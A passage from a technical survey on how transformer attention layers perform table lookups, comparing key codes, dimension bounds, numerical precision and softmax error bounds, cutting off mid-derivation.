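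$$N^2 \le m\left(N + N(N-1)\varepsilon^2\right), \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad m \ge \frac{N}{1 + \varepsilon^2(N-1)}.$$

This bound is useful when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, 1,000 keys need at least 715 coordinates, so allowing this much overlap saves less than a third of the one-hot width. More generally, Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, use the bound to prove that fewer than $2m$ vectors fit into $m$ dimensions if $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/\sqrt{2m}$. The bound is weak for larger $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1/4$, it never exceeds 16, however large $N$ is.

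Replacing each key with a longer vector makes the bound grow with $N$. The products of every two coordinates of a key $x$, suitably weighted, form a vector with $m(m+1)/2$ coordinates. The dot product of two such vectors is $(x \cdot y)^2$, so the overlaps fall from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^2$. For 1,000 keys with $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the bound on the longer vectors is $m(m+1)/2 \ge 204$, so $m$ is at least 20. For a million keys, products of five coordinates give the strongest bound, $m \ge 35$.

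Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, proved the general form of this result. There is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$m \ge c\,\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)} \qquad \text{whenever } \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \le \varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the key dimension must therefore grow at least in proportion to $\log N$, and keys made of random signs achieve that rate. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and by their constants, which matter at practical sizes. For 1,000 keys at $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the bounds only narrow the minimum dimension to between 20 and 443.

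Larsen and Nelson point out that when $\varepsilon$ is small, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma uses more dimensions than necessary for the corners of a simplex. One-hot vectors are such corners, since any two are $\sqrt{2}$ apart. For some other sets of points, Larsen and Nelson prove that no linear map can reduce the number of dimensions below the lemma's by more than a constant factor.

The exact worst case over all sets of points remained open until Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that the necessary dimension, up to a constant factor, is the smallest of three numbers: the original dimension, the number of points minus one, and

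$$\frac{\log(2 + \varepsilon^2 N)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof halves the dimension repeatedly while keeping the total error small. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the construction for the halving step. For lookup keys with a fixed $\varepsilon$, both the old and new formulas grow with $\log N$. The new one improves on the old when $\varepsilon$ is close to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If $\varepsilon^2 N$ is about $\log N$, the earlier upper bound gave no saving over $N$ dimensions, while Jain's is smaller by a factor of about $\log N / \log\log N$.

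Another consequence of Jain's theorem is closer to attention, which takes dot products only between queries and keys. Any $N$ queries and $N$ keys of length at most 1 can be replaced by lower-dimensional vectors that preserve every query–key dot product to within $\varepsilon$. The dimension of these new vectors follows the same formula, and their lengths stay below a fixed constant. The original queries and keys do not have to be nearly orthogonal or match one another.

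### Retrieving several entries at once

A lookup returns one value, but an attention layer can also return the average of several. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) call this task *sparse averaging*. Each position holds a value and a list of $q$ positions, and the layer should return the average of the values at those positions. With $q = 1$, this is an index lookup.

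The obvious query is the sum of the $q$ wanted keys. With sign vectors, each wanted key then scores 1 plus its overlaps with the $q - 1$ others, so at least $1 - (q-1)\varepsilon$. An unwanted key can score up to $q\varepsilon$. To be sure of separating them, we need

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{2q-1},$$

and since $m$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, the key dimension grows with $q^2 \log N$. For ten entries out of 1,000, the coin-flip formula gives about 10,000 coordinates. Even then the wanted keys have slightly different scores, so hard attention would select only the highest of them instead of averaging all ten.

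A better query corrects for the overlaps. Suppose we want two keys $u_1$ and $u_2$ of length 1 whose dot product is $\rho$. Both score $1 + \rho$ against their sum, so the query

$$w = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{1 + \rho}$$

gives both a score of exactly 1. If no overlap exceeds ¼, any other key scores at most $0.5/0.75 \approx 0.67$. Average-hard attention then gives each wanted entry a weight of exactly ½.

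To do this for larger $q$ without paying for $q^2$, Sanford and colleagues use a stronger condition than near-orthogonality. Let $U$ be the $m \times N$ matrix whose columns are the keys, so that $Uv$ is the combination of keys with coefficients $v$. The matrix has the *restricted isometry and orthogonality property* with tolerance $\delta$ if

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \le \|Uv\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |Uv \cdot Uv'| \le \delta\,\|v\|\,\|v'\|$$

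for every $v$ with at most $q$ non-zero coefficients and every $v'$ with at most $2q$, as long as no key has a non-zero coefficient in both. When $v$ and $v'$ each contain a single 1, this is the near-orthogonality condition with $\varepsilon = \delta$. A matrix that squeezes $N$ dimensions into $m$ must send some non-zero $v$ to 0, but the property ensures that it never does this to a combination of just a few keys.

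Random signs also satisfy this condition with positive probability once $m$ is at least a constant times $q\log N/\delta^2$. A lemma from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then gives a query for every set of $q$ keys. Each key in the set scores exactly 1, and every other key scores at most $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ in absolute value. This bound is ½ when $\delta = 1/4$, so the gap is at least ½ for every $q$ and $N$. The query's length grows only as $\sqrt{q}$.

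Sanford and colleagues conclude that one attention unit, using softmax with scaled-up queries, can approximate sparse averaging to any accuracy. A dimension on the order of $q\log N$ plus the dimension of the values is enough. The bits per coordinate need to grow only with the logarithm of $q\log N$ divided by the permitted error.

The construction can require a very large feed-forward network even when the key dimension is small. Before the attention step, this network has to turn each list of positions into the right query, and the proof allows it to be a lookup table with an entry for every possible list. For three positions out of 1,000, that is more than 166 million entries. The theorem is about how much information has to pass through the attention layer, and it does not limit the computation done at each position separately.

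The linear growth with $q$ is nearly unavoidable. Sanford and colleagues show this with two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a string of $q$ bits and want to know whether both strings have a 1 in the same place. To always get the right answer, they must exchange at least $q$ bits. Each place in the strings corresponds to two positions in the input. One position always holds −1, and the other holds +1 if Bob's bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. For each place, Alice lists the position with Bob's bit if her own bit is 1, and the position with the fixed −1 if her bit is 0. The average of the listed values is −1 if the strings share no 1, and at least $-1 + 2/q$ if they do.

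If a single attention unit could approximate every such average to within $1/(2q)$, Alice would only need to send Bob her query vector, and he could work out the rest. That vector has $m$ coordinates of $p$ bits each, so $mp$ must grow at least in proportion to $q$.

The factor of $\log N$, by contrast, depends on limited precision. With unlimited precision, Sanford and colleagues need only a dimension on the order of $q$, plus the dimension of the values. Their keys lie on the curve $(t, t^2, \dots, t^{2q})$, where a hyperplane can separate any $q$ of the points from the rest. For $q = 1$ the curve is the parabola $(t, t^2)$, which gives the same keys, up to scaling, as the index lookup with the score $2pj - j^2$.

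### Sparse attention patterns

Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2023), in *On the Expressive Flexibility of Self-Attention Matrices*, ask more broadly how large the key dimension must be for softmax attention to approximate any chosen table of attention weights in which most weights are 0. The table has one row for each query position and one column for each key position.

Their theorem covers tables with $n$ positions and at most $k$ non-zero weights in each row and each column. The non-zero weights in a row may differ by a factor of up to $r$. The approximation has to meet two requirements in every row: a weight that should be 0 stays below a fraction $\eta$ of any weight that should not, and the ratios between non-zero weights are correct to within a factor of $e^{\beta}$. A sufficient key dimension is

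$$m = 2\left\lceil 16k^2\left(\frac{\ln r - \ln \eta}{\beta} + 1\right)^2 \big(2\ln n + \ln(n-1) + \ln 2\big)\right\rceil.$$

With the other quantities fixed, this grows only as $\log n$. The same matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ work for every such table, and only the input vectors change. The result also holds when a mask hides later positions.

The constants are large. With $k = 2$, equal non-zero weights, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives about 59,000 coordinates for a million positions. For 1,000 positions, it exceeds $2n$, the largest dimension that the theorem allows, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. Likhosherstov and colleagues also ran simulations to find the smallest dimension at which their construction works. They generated random tables with 512 to 3,072 positions and increased $m$ until both requirements held. The dimension they found grew more slowly than the formula,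 but still fitted a logarithmic curve in every setup they tried.

This theorem has three limitations for table lookup. First, the construction chooses all the input vectors together, after the whole table of weights is known, so an entry's key can depend on which queries will look it up. In a lookup, the keys have to work for whatever query comes later. Random-sign keys do, and so do the keys of Sanford and colleagues, where only the query depends on the list of positions. Second, the limit on columns means that with $k = 1$, no two positions can look up the same entry. Third, the dimension grows with $k^2$, which Sanford and colleagues note is worse than their own dependence on $q$. However, the construction of Likhosherstov and colleagues can produce unequal weights, which sparse averaging does not cover.

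They also show that there is unlikely to be a simple rule for the exact dimension a given pattern needs. Suppose we mark the wanted positions in each row and require only that every wanted position get more weight than every unwanted one. For any fixed key dimension above 1, deciding whether some choice of inputs and matrices achieves this is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all patterns unless P = NP. For dimension 1, they give a polynomial-time algorithm.

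## Can keys be made shorter still, and what is lost?

Random-sign keys take 443 coordinates for 1,000 keys because they keep every wrong key's score at ¼ or below. Hard attention only requires the right key to score highest, so keys can shrink to ten coordinates, or even two. Shortening them either narrows the gap between the best two scores or makes the numbers in the vectors larger. Hand-built transformers mostly use four such short codes, based on signs, points on a circle, squares and layer normalisation.

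### Sign codes

A sign code, which Wei and colleagues used with their null key, writes the key's number in binary and replaces each 0 with −1. There are $2^w$ such vectors with $w$ coordinates, so $N$ keys need $w = \lceil \log_2 N \rceil$, which is 10 for 1,000 keys and 20 for a million. Two keys that differ in $h$ bits have dot product $w - 2h$, so a match scores $w$ and the nearest wrong key scores $w - 2$. If we scale the keys to length 1, these scores become 1 and $1 - 2/w$, and the gap between them is $2/w$, or 0.2 for 1,000 keys and 0.1 for a million.

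Lookup by dot product can fail if the keys use 0s instead of −1s. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can run ordinary computer programs with little slowdown if they write out intermediate steps. One of its constructions stores memory addresses as vectors of 0s and 1s, and the paper states that two of these have dot product $w$ exactly when they are equal. This is false, since a query for 001 scores 1 against 001, 011, 101 and 111, and a query for 000 scores 0 against every key. Replacing the 0s with −1s makes the statement true.

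Sign codes suit lookups where the transformer has to calculate the key. With random-sign keys, by contrast, no simple rule turns the key for 7 into the key for 8. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) built a transformer that acts as a small general-purpose computer when its output is fed back in as input. It keeps the address of its next instruction as a sign vector, uses that vector as a query to fetch the instruction, and then adds 1 to the address. They show that a feedforward network with one hidden layer of $8w$ units can add two $w$-bit numbers, so 10-bit addresses need 80 units. Bates does the addition with a chain of binary adders.

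The keys also work at low precision, because their entries are ±1 and the scores are small whole numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use binary position codes in transformers whose width and depth grow with the logarithm of the context length. They argue that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with 8 significant bits, is enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. Their theorem requires, among other things, that the format can represent an attention weight of $1/n$ for $n$ positions, and the smallest normal number in bfloat16 is about $10^{-38}$.

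Keys can also have lengths between 10 and 443 coordinates. For sign vectors of length 1 with $m$ coordinates, the gap is $2h/m$, where $h$ is now the smallest number of places in which any two keys differ. Any set of binary strings that differ in many places therefore makes good keys, and engineers have studied such sets for decades. Random signs are one example, but they use more coordinates than necessary. Gold codes, which GPS satellites use so that receivers can tell them apart, need far fewer for about 1,000 keys. There are 33 Gold codes of length 31, and shifting each one cyclically gives $33 \times 31 = 1{,}023$ different sign vectors. If we append a 1 to each, any two have dot product −8, 0 or 8, while each has dot product 32 with itself. So 32 coordinates are enough to keep 1,000 keys within $\varepsilon = 1/4$ of orthogonal.

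For a million keys, Gold codes must be 1,023 long, the length GPS uses. They are longer than the 885 random signs that suffice for $\varepsilon = 1/4$, but their overlaps are at most 0.064.

### Points on a circle

The evenly spaced keys of Hampe and colleagues have the coordinates

$$k_j = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{N},\; \sin\frac{2\pi j}{N}\right).$$

The dot product of two such keys is the cosine of the angle between them, so the two neighbours of the matching key score

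$$\cos\frac{2\pi}{N} \approx 1 - \frac{2\pi^2}{N^2}.$$

For 1,000 keys the gap is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly 20 times the $1/N^2$ that Hampe and colleagues use in their proof. Equal spacing makes the smallest angle between keys as large as possible, so no other set of 1,000 length-1 keys with two coordinates has a wider gap. Values also lie on a circle, so each table entry takes four numbers, which is the embedding dimension in their theorem.

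Half precision, a 16-bit format that rounds 0.9999 to 1, is too coarse for 1,000 keys. The query for key 0 is $(1, 0)$, and its scores against keys 1, 2, 3, 997, 998 and 999 all round to 1. If the table contains all seven keys, they tie, and average-hard attention returns the mean of their values.

A second frequency widens the gap a great deal. Each key gets two more coordinates, which place it on a second circle where it moves $f$ steps for every step on the first:

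$$k_j = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{N},\; \sin\frac{2\pi j}{N},\; \cos\frac{2\pi f j}{N},\; \sin\frac{2\pi f j}{N}\right).$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $f = 88$, neighbouring keys are 0.36° apart on the first circle and 31.7° apart on the second. A wrong key scores close to the match only if it is near the right key on both circles. The worst case is a key 23 places away, which is 8.3° away on the first circle. On the second circle it is $23 \times 88 = 2{,}024$ steps of 0.36° away, which is two full turns plus 24 steps, so it ends up 8.6° from the right key. Its dot product is 1.978, compared with 2 for the match, a gap of 0.0218.

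Hampe and colleagues found this pair of frequencies, [1, 88], by trying every pair. They report that it raises the margin in attention scores from 0.000010 to 0.007698. Both margins are dot-product gaps divided by the square root of the embedding dimension, which is 4 for one frequency and 8 for two. They also tried every set of four frequencies, but for sets of eight they could only take the best of 100 million random samples. More frequencies also let the hand-built lookup work under softmax at temperatures closer to the usual 1.

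Adding frequencies widens the gap because it lets the keys sit farther apart, and the gap grows with the squared distance between neighbouring keys. On a circle, $N$ points are about $1/N$ apart, so the gap shrinks as $1/N^2$. Two frequencies spread the keys over a surface, where $N$ points can be about $1/\sqrt{N}$ apart, so the gap need only shrink as $1/N$. With $\ell$ well-chosen frequencies, it shrinks roughly as $N^{-2/\ell}$. Once $\ell$ grows in proportion to $\log N$, the gap can stay constant, but the key dimension then grows as it does for nearly orthogonal vectors.

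### The quadratic code

The quadratic code is the one behind the index lookup with the score $2qj - j^2$. Yang and colleagues credit it to Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*. The query for position $q$ is $(q, 1)$ and the key at position $j$ is $(2j, -j^2)$, so the score is

$$2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (j - q)^2.$$

The gap is therefore 1 with only two coordinates, however many positions there are.

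This code looks better than every other short code only because its vectors are so long. The key for position 1,000 is $(2{,}000,\, -1{,}000{,}000)$, and attention has to distinguish a score of 1,000,000 from one of 999,999. If we shrink the vectors until the longest query and the longest key have length 1, the gap falls to $10^{-9}$. Using $(q, N)$ and $(2j, -j^2/N)$ balances the coordinates better and gives the same scores, but the gap at length 1 is still only $3 \times 10^{-7}$. It shrinks as $1/N^2$, just as it does on the circle.

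Large numbers also cause rounding errors. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, which is $4{,}096^2$, so every square is exact up to position 4,096. The square of 4,097 is 16,785,409, which rounds to 16,785,408. If the hardware also rounds each product before adding, a query for position 4,097 gets the same score, 16,785,408, against positions 4,096, 4,097 and 4,098. In bfloat16, the first inexact square is at position 17.

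Scaling is another problem, because transformers often get numbers by averaging over the positions read so far. Position $i$ may therefore have $q/i$ and $1/i$ instead of $q$ and 1. Using $(q/i,\, 1/i)$ as the query multiplies every score by $1/i$. The right position still scores highest, but its lead over the next-best position shrinks to 0.001 at position 1,000.

Yang and colleagues write that the lookup also still works when the keys are scaled by a factor such as $1/i$ or $1/n$. For keys, this holds only if they all share the same factor, such as $1/n$. If each position $j$ scales its own key by $1/j$, the key becomes $(2, -j)$ and the score becomes $2q - j$, which is highest at position 1 whatever the query.

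### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal solved the scaling problem in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) by using a part that most transformers already have. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole vector by a positive number therefore makes no difference to the result. The layer-norm hash of a number $v$ is, at length 1,

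$$\phi(v) = \frac{(v,\, 1,\, -v,\, -1)}{\sqrt{2v^2 + 2}}.$$

The coordinates add up to 0, so subtracting the mean changes nothing and layer normalisation only rescales the vector. Suppose position 700 needs the value at position 300 but has only the averages $300/700$ and $1/700$. Applying layer normalisation to these two numbers and their negatives gives exactly $\phi(300)$. Position 300 can make the same vector from 1 and $1/300$, so the query and the key match even though their inputs were scaled differently.

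The score of a query $q$ against a key $k$ is

$$\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k) = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2 + 1)(k^2 + 1)}},$$

which is 1 only if $q = k$. It is also the cosine of the angle between the two-dimensional vectors $(q, 1)$ and $(k, 1)$. The hash is thus a circle code in disguise, and its last two coordinates only serve to make the mean 0. But its points are very unevenly spaced. The vector $(v, 1)$ makes an angle of 45° with the horizontal axis for $v = 1$, 26.6° for $v = 2$ and 0.057° for $v = 1{,}000$, so large numbers crowd together near 0°.

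To find the gap, call the score $s$. Multiplying out gives

$$(q^2+1)(k^2+1) - (qk+1)^2 = (q-k)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - s^2 = \frac{(q-k)^2}{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}.$$

When $s$ is close to 1, $1 - s^2 = (1-s)(1+s)$ is almost exactly $2(1-s)$. The gap between the two largest of $N$ numbers, which differ by 1, is therefore

$$1 - s \approx \frac{1}{2N^4}.$$

For 1,000 keys, the gap is $5 \times 10^{-13}$. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of $1/(4(N^2+1)^2)$, about half the true gap. Two other papers scale the hash differently, which makes the gap larger but leaves its ratio to the match score the same. In the *Cookbook* version, a match scores 4 and the gap is $2 \times 10^{-12}$. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a match scores 2 and the gap is $10^{-12}$.

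Such a gap is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, since 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The hash's gap falls below that spacing after about 50 positions, and below the 64-bit spacing after about 8,000. Brösamle and Eckstein likewise argue that rounding can break earlier constructions of this kind at short context lengths, even at 32 bits.

Ordinary layer normalisation is also not quite suitable, because it acts on everything a position stores. Unrelated numbers in the same vector then change the scale of the hash, possibly by a different factor at each position. Yang and colleagues avoid this by first applying a linear map that masks out the other coordinates. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* also assumes such a step, which standard transformers don't have.

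### Comparing the codes

The table gives the gap in dot products before the division by $\sqrt{m}$. All keys have length 1 except the quadratic ones.

| Code | Coordinates, 1,000 keys | Gap | Coordinates, 1,000,000 keys | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Random signs | 443 | at least 0.75 | 885 | at least 0.75 |
| Gold codes | 32 | 0.75 | 1,023 | 0.94 |
| Sign code | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 |
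| Circle, two frequencies | 4 | 0.011 | 4 | about $10^{-5}$ at best |
| Circle, one frequency | 2 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ | 4 | $5 \times 10^{-25}$ |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1, with entries up to $10^6$ | 2 | 1, with entries up to $10^{12}$ |

Dimension, gap, vector length and precision trade off against one another, so none of them is very informative alone. The quadratic code and one-hot keys both have a gap of 1, but a 16-bit format works for one-hot keys and fails on the quadratic code within the first 50 positions.

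However few coordinates the keys have, those coordinates must hold at least $\log_2 N$ bits in total to give $N$ keys different vectors. The sign code meets this minimum for 1,000 keys, with ten coordinates of one bit each. The circle has fewer coordinates but needs about 16 bits to resolve its gap, while the quadratic code needs about 20 and the layer-norm hash about 41. In general, the circle needs about $2\log_2 N$ bits and the hash about $4\log_2 N$. Giannou and colleagues likewise note that more bits per coordinate could remove the need for a width that grows with $\log N$.

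Scaling up the vectors doesn't help with rounding. If we multiply every query by 1,000, the gap grows a thousandfold, but so do the scores and the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

Some codes also fall much further short of the largest gap possible in their dimension than others do. With three coordinates, 1,000 keys spread evenly over an ordinary sphere would have a gap of about 0.007. The layer-norm hash uses four coordinates and has a gap ten billion times smaller. The benefit is that it ignores scale, but this tradeoff makes sense only if the transformer can't get the number at its proper size.

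The choice of code should therefore depend on where the query comes from. If the query is a token, the model can read the key from its embedding table, and any code will work. If the transformer has to calculate the query, the code must support arithmetic. On the circle, adding 1 to a key rotates it by a fixed angle, which a single matrix can do. Arithmetic on sign codes requires the feedforward network that Giannou and colleagues describe. For the layer-norm hash, Li and colleagues show how to compute $\phi(av + b)$ from $\phi(v)$ for any constants $a$ and $b$, using a linear map and another normalisation.

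Small gaps between scores are a bigger problem under softmax than under hard attention, because the model must multiply the scores by a large factor to concentrate the weight on one entry. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that if the gap shrinks as a power of the sequence length, this factor must grow as a power of the length. The circle and the layer-norm hash both have this problem. A sign code needs a much smaller factor, since its gap shrinks only as $1/\log N$.

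## How much error does soft attention add to a lookup?

Soft attention gives some weight to every visible entry, so a lookup returns the right value mixed with a little of every wrong one. The score gap $\gamma$ limits how much of the wrong values gets in. Suppose a table has $n$ entries, one of them matches the query, and every other entry scores at least $\gamma$ below it. Write $*$ for the matching position. At temperature 1, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_*}$ gives

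$$\alpha_* = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{-(s_* - s_j)}} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\gamma}},$$

because each of the $n-1$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-\gamma}$. The wrong entries share the remaining weight:

$$1 - \alpha_* \le \frac{(n-1)e^{-\gamma}}{1 + (n-1)e^{-\gamma}} \le (n-1)e^{-\gamma}.$$

Hard attention would give the match a weight of 1 and everything else 0. Soft attention gives the match $1 - \alpha_*$ too little and the other entries, taken together, the same amount too much. The total weight error is therefore

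$$2(1 - \alpha_*) \le 2(n-1)e^{-\gamma},$$

and the retrieval error is at most this number times $v_{\max}$, the size of the largest value. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved the bound in the slightly looser form $2ne^{-\gamma}$, which later papers usually cite. At another temperature, $\gamma/\tau$ takes the place of $\gamma$.

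In the small table, with values 5, 7, 2 and 9, let the query for c score 1 against c and 0 against the other keys, and let a mask hide the query's own position. The entry for c gets a weight of $e/(e+3) = 0.475$ and the others get 0.175 each, so the layer returns

$$0.475 \cdot 2 + 0.175 \cdot (5 + 7 + 9) \approx 4.62$$

instead of 2. With a gap of 10 it returns 2.0007. The bound on the retrieval error is 0.0025 in that case, about four times the true error. With a gap of 1 the bound is almost 20, which is no help at all, since a weighted average of the four values must lie between 2 and 9.

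The bound is loose here partly because it must hold for the worst possible values. The retrieval error is a weighted sum of the differences $v_j - v_*$, so it is at most $1 - \alpha_*$ times the largest of those differences. But some tables come close to the bound. If the match holds 1, every other entry holds −1, and all the wrong entries score exactly $\gamma$ below the match, the error is $2(1 - \alpha_*)$. Improving the bound much would therefore require knowing more about the scores than their gap.

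### Longer tables need a wider gap

The factor $n - 1$ matters a lot when the gap is small. The table below shows the match's weight when all the wrong entries tie, as they do with one-hot keys, and the gap needed for that weight to reach 99%.

| Entries | Weight at gap 1 | Weight at gap 10 | Gap needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47.5% | 99.99% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 95.7% | 11.5 |
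| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 18.4 |

The last column comes from solving the first inequality for $\gamma$. To guarantee the match a weight of at least $1 - \eta$, the gap must be at least

$$\gamma \ge \ln\frac{(1-\eta)(n-1)}{\eta}.$$

*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives this condition for a memory in which context can raise or lower each entry's score. In the paper's simulations, no retrieval fell below the corresponding curve.

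The required gap grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but if all scores stay within a range of fixed width $R$, no entry can get more weight than $1/(1 + (n-1)e^{-R})$, which tends to 0 as the table gets longer. *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)* (2024) describes the same effect in a model trained to find the largest item in a set. The model's attention focused sharply on the right item in sets of the sizes it had trained on, but spread towards equal weights as the sets grew.

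*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites a softmax network tested on a task of this kind, where the answer is the class of the item with the highest priority. The network gets only 22.6% of sets right at 4,096 items. Leaked weight may not be the main cause of the errors, because a replication of the network scored 17.6%, and lowering its softmax temperature to zero raised this only to 36.3%. This suggests that in many sets the highest score was already on the wrong item, an error that no bound based on the gap can cover.

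### Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$

Dividing the dot products by $\sqrt{m}$ makes no difference under hard attention, but under softmax it has the same effect as raising the temperature to $\sqrt{m}$.

In the small table, one-hot keys have four coordinates, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.5 and the layer returns 5.23, which is most of the way to the plain average of 5.75. With 1,000 one-hot keys, the gap falls to 0.032. If all 1,000 keys are in the table, the match gets 0.103% of the weight, barely more than the 0.1% it would get from an equal split. The lookup has practically stopped working, although hard attention would still return the right value every time.

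For the matching key to get 99% of the attention weight, the attention scores would have to be 364 times as large. A factor of 31.6 would cancel the division by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of keys, and another factor of 11.5 would widen the gap between the matching key's score and the others. Adding more one-hot keys makes an accurate lookup harder for two reasons. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, and a larger full table needs a wider gap.

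Brösamle and Eckstein note that multiplying both $W^Q$ and $W^K$ by a constant $c$ multiplies the gap by $c^2$, so a factor of about 19 in each matrix is enough to make the gap 364 times as large. Their own queries and keys contain only −1, 0 and 1, so every dot product is a whole number and different scores are at least $1/\sqrt{m}$ apart.

### Worst case and typical case

For nearly orthogonal keys, the basic bound treats every wrong key as if it overlapped with the query as much as the worst one might. Take the 1,000 random-sign keys with 443 coordinates, put all of them in the table, and multiply the dot products by $\beta = 10$ instead of dividing them by $\sqrt{m}$. The match scores 10. No overlap exceeds ¼, so no wrong key scores above 2.5, and the gap is at least 7.5. The match is therefore guaranteed a weight of

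$$\frac{1}{1 + 999\,e^{-7.5}} \approx 0.64.$$

The guarantee allows for 999 overlaps of ¼ at once, but a typical overlap is far smaller. The dot product $x$ of two random-sign keys has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{443} \approx 0.048$, so an overlap of ¼ is more than five standard deviations from the mean.

To find the typical weight, we need the average of $e^{\beta x}$, which is what a wrong key contributes to the softmax sum. The overlap $x$ is a sum of $m$ independent terms, each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$ with equal probability. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so

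$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\beta x} = \left(\frac{e^{\beta/m} + e^{-\beta/m}}{2}\right)^{m} = \cosh\!\left(\frac{\beta}{m}\right)^{m} \le e^{\beta^2/(2m)}.$$

For $\beta = 10$ and $m = 443$ this average is 1.12. The 999 wrong keys together contribute about 1,118, while the match contributes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. The match then gets

$$\frac{22{,}026}{22{,}026 + 1{,}118} \approx 0.95,$$

and this figure varies by only about 0.001 from one query to the next. One-hot keys, which have no overlap at all, would give 0.957 with the same multiplier. So replacing 1,000 coordinates with 443 costs half a percentage point of weight, even though the guarantee drops by more than 30.

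Random overlaps effectively reduce the gap from $\beta$ to about $\beta - \beta^2/(2m)$, here from 10 to 9.89. Keys can therefore be much shorter than the guarantee requires. With only 64 coordinates, the key dimension of the original transformer, some of the 499,500 pairs of random-sign keys will overlap by more than ¼. Yet the typical weight of the match is still 0.91, and even a wrong key with an overlap of 0.6 would get less than 2% of the weight.

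The leaked values tend to cancel as well. If the values are also random-sign vectors of length 1, the average of the 999 wrong ones has a length of about 0.03, and its weight in the output is 0.05. Nearly all of the retrieval error then comes from the right value being scaled to 95% of its length, and the output points in almost the same direction as the right value.

All this assumes that the keys are random. A trained model may well give similar tokens similar embeddings, and a query for one of them would then have large overlaps with several keys. For such a query, it is safer to use the worst-case bound.

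### The shape of the scores

For a given gap $\gamma$, one-hot keys put the most weight on wrong entries, because every wrong entry scores exactly $\gamma$ below the match. Other keys produce scores that keep falling with distance from the match, so most entries contribute almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues analyse scores that drop by at least $\gamma$ with every step away from the matching position, a pattern they call a ziggurat:

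$$s_j \le s_* - |j - *|\,\gamma.$$

At most two positions are $k$ steps from the match, one on each side, and each of them contributes at most $e^{-k\gamma}$ relative to the match. The contributions form a geometric series:

$$r = \sum_{j \neq *} e^{-(s_* - s_j)} \le 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} e^{-k\gamma} = \frac{2e^{-\gamma}}{1 - e^{-\gamma}}.$$

Since $\alpha_* = 1/(1+r)$, the total weight error is

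$$2(1 - \alpha_*) = \frac{2r}{1+r} \le \frac{4e^{-\gamma}}{1 + e^{-\gamma}} \le 4e^{-\gamma},$$

and the retrieval error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$. The number of entries has dropped out. With a gap of 1, the match keeps at least 46% of the weight however long the table is, while with one-hot keys it would have 0.27% of the weight among 1,000 entries.

With the quadratic code for index lookup, scores fall off even faster. If we multiply the scores by $\gamma$, position $j$ scores $\gamma(j-t)^2$ below the queried position $t$. With $\gamma = 1$, position $t$ gets at least 56% of the attention weight.

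The bound of $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$ still doesn't help if the values grow with the length of the table, as they do when each position stores its own number, $v_j = j$. Yang and colleagues need this lookup for counting. Attention computes averages, so a transformer can easily find that 3/10 of the symbols so far are 1s. To turn that fraction into the count 3, it looks up position 3 and returns the number stored there.

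For these values they prove that the quadratic code has an error of at most $\tfrac{3}{2}e^{-\gamma}$ whenever $\gamma \ge 1$. The softmax weights are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma(j-t)^2}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma(j-t)^2} \ge 1.$$

The error is the size of $\sum_j \alpha_j (j - t)$. Positions to the left of $t$ contribute negative terms and positions to the right contribute positive ones, so the two sides partly cancel, and the error is at most the larger side. Either side is at most

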